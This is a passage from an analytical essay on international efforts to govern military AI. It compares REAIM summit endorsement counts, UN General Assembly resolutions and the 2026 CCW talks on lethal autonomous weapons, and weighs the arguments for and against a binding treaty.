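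The Seoul figures differ only slightly. The Japan Times (2024) reported that 60 of 96 countries gave endorsements. A day later, *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gave 61, so one government may have joined late. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) also gives 96 and 61 but says that 30 countries declined, although the difference is 35. A figure of 30 would fit the ministry's count of "over 90" states at the ministerial meeting, since 61 and 30 add up to 91.

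The disagreement about Russia is more serious. The Japan Times listed it among the participants that refused to endorse the Blueprint, but Just Security had reported shortly before the summit that the hosts had not invited it. Russia had also not been invited to the summit in The Hague, after its invasion of Ukraine. Just Security's account is more specific and drew on talks with the organizers. Russia may have been invited late, but that seems unlikely.

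By the A Coruña summit, the United States had also dropped out. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed on the closing day, 5 February 2026, according to a Reuters report that Dawn published as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Three weeks later, RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) counted 40, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), an undated list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45 names. The counts differ because governments kept joining after the summit. The Reuters report wrongly says China stayed out of both earlier summits. Reuters' earlier report, *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, had recorded China's signature in The Hague.

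About 71% of the states attending endorsed the first text, 64% the second, and 41% the third on the day, or 53% by the later list. The documents grew more specific, which might explain some of the decline, but politics clearly explains some of it too. In *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Waldersee (2026) reports that delegates said tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitant to sign. The consensus that Shoker and co-authors saw in early 2024 had weakened by that September and was weaker again in 2026.

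Support extended beyond American allies. Of the 45 names on the Spanish list, 24 are NATO members, but the list also includes Pakistan, Kenya, Ghana, Morocco and Singapore. Austria, which had withheld its support in The Hague, is on it as well.

The outcome document of REAIM (2026) is the most practical of the three. It invites governments to test systems for defined uses, keep audit trails, report incidents, and name an official to coordinate the work, such as a chief responsible AI officer. It also states that decision-support software should not replace human judgment. It warns that AI could advance faster than the methods for checking it, and mentions artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

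The A Coruña text's section on confidence-building comes closest to what Shoker and co-authors wanted. Under it, states should consider joint exercises, visits to each other's facilities, and arrangements for communicating in a crisis. They should also share their policies and their methods for legal review and risk assessment, where national security permits. This covers how governments test their systems, but the Lawfare proposal was for them to share the test results. A government could therefore follow the A Coruña text in full without disclosing any weakness in its systems.

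The final text again left out the nuclear clause. An expert commission set up by the Netherlands had recommended a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts, but RSIS found none of these in the text. RSIS thought the nuclear omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on their arsenals. That can't fully explain the omission, since the United States had endorsed a non-binding nuclear clause in Seoul, though a binding agreement would be a much larger step.

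### The General Assembly takes up the subject

Brazil, India and South Africa had been cautious in The Hague because they did not want states to build norms outside the UN, and China had also recommended working through the UN. The General Assembly was therefore an obvious place to seek wider agreement. In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored resolution 79/239, on military AI and its implications for international peace and security. The resolution began a consultation but did not create rules. Governments had until 11 April 2025 to submit their views (Afina and Persi Paoli 2025), which the Secretary-General then used for a report.

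A second resolution, 80/58, followed in 2025 and called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, which RSIS expected in June 2026. Their outcome is unconfirmed. The move to the UN had addressed an objection from China and India, but by then the United States had turned against this kind of resolution.

Some observers blamed the UN process for the small number of endorsements at A Coruña. RSIS called this misleading, because the same two countries had sponsored the UN resolutions and founded the summits. This shows that the sponsors did not intend the two processes to compete, but some governments may still have preferred the UN and seen less need for another summit document.

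### How Deeks's predictions have fared

Deeks's main expectation, that states would not conclude a binding global agreement on military AI, has held so far. It is hard to refute, however, because Deeks made an exception for a major crisis without saying what would count as one. Deeks was also right that states could agree that existing international law applies. The Seoul and A Coruña texts both affirm this, but with qualifiers such as "as applicable" that leave much open to dispute.

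The Lima statement partly matches Deeks's prediction about nuclear command and control. It is as narrow as predicted, but Russia did not join it.

The American record supports Deeks on national rules, since President Trump could order a new version of Directive 3000.09 without consulting another government. Examples of the sanctions and prosecutions are harder to find, and in July 2025 Deeks still described them as measures that states might take against the misuse of AI.

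The record is most ambiguous for small groups of allies. NATO's members had already agreed on principles for responsible AI in 2021, more than a year before Deeks wrote, and were working on a certification standard. Outsiders would not necessarily know if they have since agreed on anything more detailed in private, as Deeks expected. REAIM doesn't fit the prediction well either. Its endorsers are too numerous and varied to be a small group of like-minded states, but without the three largest military powers, their agreement is far from global.

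The predictions also did not cover a split among the allies. Britain, Canada and Australia, all members of the Five Eyes, endorsed a text on military AI at A Coruña that the United States did not endorse.

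## Whether autonomous weapons need a binding treaty

The REAIM texts and the Political Declaration cover all military AI and are not binding. In the narrower UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), governments are debating whether new law should bind the states that build them. On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to draw up an instrument by 2028 but did not agree on whether it would be binding.

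Lawfare has hosted this debate since 2013, when it published *A Policy Paper on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which introduced a paper in which law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued against a ban.

### The case for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty start from human control. If a machine picks the target, they argue, a person must still be able to judge whether the attack is lawful and to stop it. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to delegates on 1 September, asked them to keep four parts of this idea in their draft:

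- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether the weapon's use meets legal obligations and ethical concerns;
- limits on the scale of an operation, the type of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements;
- an assurance that only a human can change the targets or the mission;
- a way to deactivate or neutralize the weapon.

These rules would allow some autonomous weapons. An army could launch a munition that searches for one model of tank, but would have to limit the area, the flight time and the number of attacks. The munition could not switch from tanks to trucks by itself, and someone would need a way to disable it.

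The second argument is accountability. Humanitarian law holds commanders responsible for unlawful attacks, but a commander may not have foreseen what the weapon would do, and the weapon itself cannot be tried. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) finds the problem hardest with weapons that are highly but not fully autonomous, where a person had some part in the attack but perhaps not a decisive one.

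Some states and campaigners also object on moral grounds, however accurate the weapons are. When a UN committee approved the first resolution on these weapons, Egypt's delegate said that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Stop Killer Robots calls such killing "digital dehumanisation".

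Most supporters want a two-tier treaty that would ban some weapons and regulate the rest. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for states to conclude one by the end of 2026. ASIL's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law* explains that they would prohibit systems that target people without human involvement. They would also limit where, when and for how long armed forces use other systems, and require effective supervision.

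Supporters of two tiers can still disagree widely over where the line should go. China also favours the design, but in 2022 it proposed banning only weapons that are lethal, allow no human intervention, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately and evolve beyond human control. A weapon would need all five traits, so one with an off switch would not be banned. Human Rights Watch wants to ban all autonomous weapons that target people, though it was willing to leave that for the negotiations.

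Existing law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, so supporters of a treaty need to explain what it would add. They mainly argue that general rules leave each government to decide what those rules require of a new kind of weapon. In September 2026 Austria's delegate warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The argument is good because humanitarian law requires attackers to take precautions but doesn't specify how long a weapon may search for a target or how large an area it may cover.

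### The case against negotiating now

The State Department explained the American position in March 2023, in a statement to Breaking Defense for *‘Not the right time’*. A spokesperson said an attempt to negotiate a binding text "is likely to fail" because governments still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was. A broad definition of autonomous weapons could include an ordinary landmine, which goes off without any human decision, while China's would include almost no weapons.

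The department wanted the talks to clarify how existing law applies. It offered a 2022 proposal by the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea as a foundation. The spokesperson said that states that wanted a treaty could support the proposal as an intermediate step, and that once that work was done the group could "responsibly develop" a binding instrument. Washington's stated objection was therefore to the timing, not to every possible treaty.

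According to Breaking Defense, US officials also feared that a treaty would hold back useful and even life-saving technology in the countries that complied. Like Kahn, they thought that rules on weapons alone would miss other dangerous uses of AI, such as software that mistakes a hospital for a military base.

Anderson and Waxman had made the first of these points in 2013. They predicted that a ban would not stop the states that would be most dangerous with such weapons, and that it might keep others from developing automation that spares civilians. They thought existing law was robust enough if governments reviewed new weapons carefully, compared their methods and gradually built common standards.

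In the Lawfare podcast *Governing the Use of Autonomous Weapons and AI in Warfare* (McBrien, Kahn and Patja, 2024), Kahn favoured confidence-building measures and other incremental steps over an all-out ban. A year earlier, Kahn had called such measures "baby steps, almost" and told Breaking Defense that they would deal with "applications that are happening today", whereas the autonomous weapons that campaigners wanted to ban "aren't being developed yet".

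The war in Gaza, which the podcast discussed, supports the first half of that claim. Israel used AI to suggest targets, and the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes operators who spent about twenty seconds on each suggestion from the Lavender system. Because a person authorized each strike, a treaty on autonomous weapons might not have applied. The second half is harder to defend because Israel already had the Harpy, a munition that searches an area for enemy radar and attacks it without further orders.

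The argument that only law-abiding states would obey a treaty is too broad, because it applies to every arms treaty and to voluntary texts as well. Klare told Breaking Defense that a state could endorse the Political Declaration and then violate it "with impunity". A treaty would at least make the violation unlawful, although other states might not be able to detect it.

The point about scope is sounder, but it is a reason to have other agreements alongside a treaty. The Defense Department said the Political Declaration was no substitute for the six-country proposal on weapons.

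### How the Geneva talks work

The CCW, the UN treaty under which the talks are held, has 128 parties. In November 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which took place the following spring. A formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, took over the talks in 2017. By 2019 it had agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use.

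The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. This keeps the major military powers in the talks, but it also lets the least willing of them determine how fast the talks move. In December 2021, speaking for sixteen states, Switzerland (2021) told the parties that the end of that year's work had "disappointed us deeply".

In 2023 the parties gave the group a new three-year mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging whether the instrument would be a treaty or something weaker. The group met for ten days a year. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined governments' proposals into a draft known as the rolling text, which he revised as delegations argued over it.

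The November 2024 version called for weapons that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and for measures against harmful bias. It also listed possible limits on their use, such as keeping them away from places with many civilians. By September 2025, several dozen states were ready to negotiate a treaty based on the draft. Stop Killer Robots counted 42 states behind a joint statement, while the Lieber Institute counted 39.

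### Judgment or control

The main wording dispute was over the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". At the March 2026 session, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of this kind, or one of "meaningful human control", for a weapon's whole life, from design to use. The US delegation rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

According to the Lieber Institute, US delegates argued that existing law does not require a standard of control and that no single threshold suits every weapon. A system that shoots down incoming drones may need less human input in the moment than a munition that circles over a city. The delegates also argued that focusing too much on technical control over a machine could obscure the responsibility of the people who use it.

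The objection to a single threshold applies only weakly to this phrase, because "context-appropriate" already allows the standard to vary. The real difference is probably the word "control". A commander can exercise judgment before launch, as Directive 3000.09 permits, and then leave the weapon to find its target. Control suggests someone can still limit or stop the weapon afterwards, or at least predict what it will do. "Good faith" would presumably also protect a commander who made an honest mistake.

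### Three votes in New York

Treaty supporters also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto but resolutions of this kind are not binding. The Assembly passed a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) three years in a row.

| | December 2023 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 78/241 | 79/62 | 80/57 |
| Main request | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | Two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025 | Completion of the Geneva text "with a view to future negotiations" |
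| For, against, abstaining | 152, 4, 11 | 166, 3, 15 | 156, 5, 8 (committee vote in November) |
| United States | For | For | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |

None of the three ordered treaty negotiations. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) asked the Geneva experts to finish early, preferably by the end of 2025, but they did not. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian official who played a key part in drafting the resolution, told Klare (*UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, 2024) that he regretted the short consultations and the lack of a clearer focus on regulation. Ninety-six states attended the consultations in May 2025.

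The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) was more modest in one way, since it set up no further consultations. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called it "extremely disappointing" that the text did not launch negotiations. The United States nevertheless changed its vote, while China abstained. The new reference to future negotiations may have been one reason for the US change, but that change also fits the Trump administration's wider turn against UN resolutions on military AI.

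Support had not faded a year later. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reported the result of another vote in October 2026.

### The text of September 2026

The expert group's last session ran from 31 August 2026 into the early hours of 5 September, and the group adopted its report by consensus. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining LAWS, which the State Department had said in 2023 was missing.

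Besides giving a definition, the report restricts systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law and lists both control and human judgment as requirements for compliance. The placement of "human" may matter. Human Rights Watch had asked delegates to attach it to both nouns, but the chair and the US delegate each described the result as "control and human judgment". Even so, the United States had accepted the word "control", which it rejected in March.

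Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what the group took out at the insistence of Russia, the United States and others:

- references to the design and development of weapons;
- international law other than humanitarian law;
- ethical considerations;
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

*美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), an article from China's Xinhua news agency, summarizes a Washington Post report on how this happened. On the final day, with UN cameras off and outside observers gone, the United States and Russia each had about ten lawyers working on the text, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. The deletions included a requirement that humans review AI-identified targets before a strike.

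Some of the deleted provisions resembled Directive 3000.09, so the United States was resisting internationally some of what it required of its own forces. A government can reinterpret or rewrite its own directive, which makes the two positions less inconsistent than they look. This directive was already under revision, and no new version had been published by late September.

Human Rights Watch still thought the text was a sufficient basis for a treaty. It counted 76 states that now wanted negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. When the parties met the following week to prepare for their November conference, Austria said that another mandate for discussion alone "will not solve any outstanding issues". Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to keep its weapons under human control. The United States praised the definition but said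 the group needed several more years, partly to work out how existing law applies and when states should review a modified weapon. It also proposed that governments voluntarily share how they meet their legal obligations, a step similar to those Kahn had recommended.

### The decision of 21 November

The conference opened on 16 November with a video message from Secretary-General António Guterres, who urged governments to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). About 100 countries supported such a move, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

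Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes in the proposed decision. Løvold favours a treaty, but the sequence is detailed:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. (A protocol is how the CCW adds rules on a particular weapon.)
2. By Friday afternoon, the plan was for a "framework protocol", which would mostly specify and codify existing law.
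3. That night, the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
4. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By half past three, after Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The parties accepted the last version. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker result to Russian opposition. Swissinfo's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) named the United States among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Both accounts can be right, since Russia appears to have held out longest over the wording, while the United States also resisted a binding result.

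Switzerland's foreign ministry called the decision "a significant step forward". That seems fair, since experts only had to formulate elements under the previous mandate, and the group must now produce an instrument by a deadline. But a non-binding declaration would satisfy the new mandate, and any party can still block a protocol.

### Had the treaty effort failed?

In 2023, Depp described the treaty talks as stalled and failed, and blamed the United States, Russia and China. "Stalled" was reasonable at the time, but "failed" now looks premature because the same talks have since produced an agreed definition and a commitment to write an instrument. Depp's account of who was to blame has held up better, at least for the United States and Russia. China's role is less clear, because it says it will support a binding instrument once states agree on definitions and scope, and it welcomed the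 experts' report in September.

Kahn's preference for incremental steps and Deeks's doubts about a binding global agreement look realistic, since the parties have agreed only on a non-binding text. But that text came from a process that treaty supporters had pushed forward for years, and there is little reason to think Russia or the United States would have proposed it without them.

The State Department's argument has weakened the most. In 2023 the department said that states first had to agree on which weapons they were discussing. They reached that agreement in September 2026, but two months later the United States still opposed a binding mandate. The original objection no longer explains the US position, although a different administration was in office by then and American delegates could point to unresolved legal questions.

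Supporters could negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty will now have to do so. No government could veto such a treaty, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined, so Anderson and Waxman's objection that a ban would miss the states that matter most would apply here too. Supporters are also divided over the idea. South Africa wanted the November conference to open treaty negotiations, but in September it warned against moving the talks out of the CCW.
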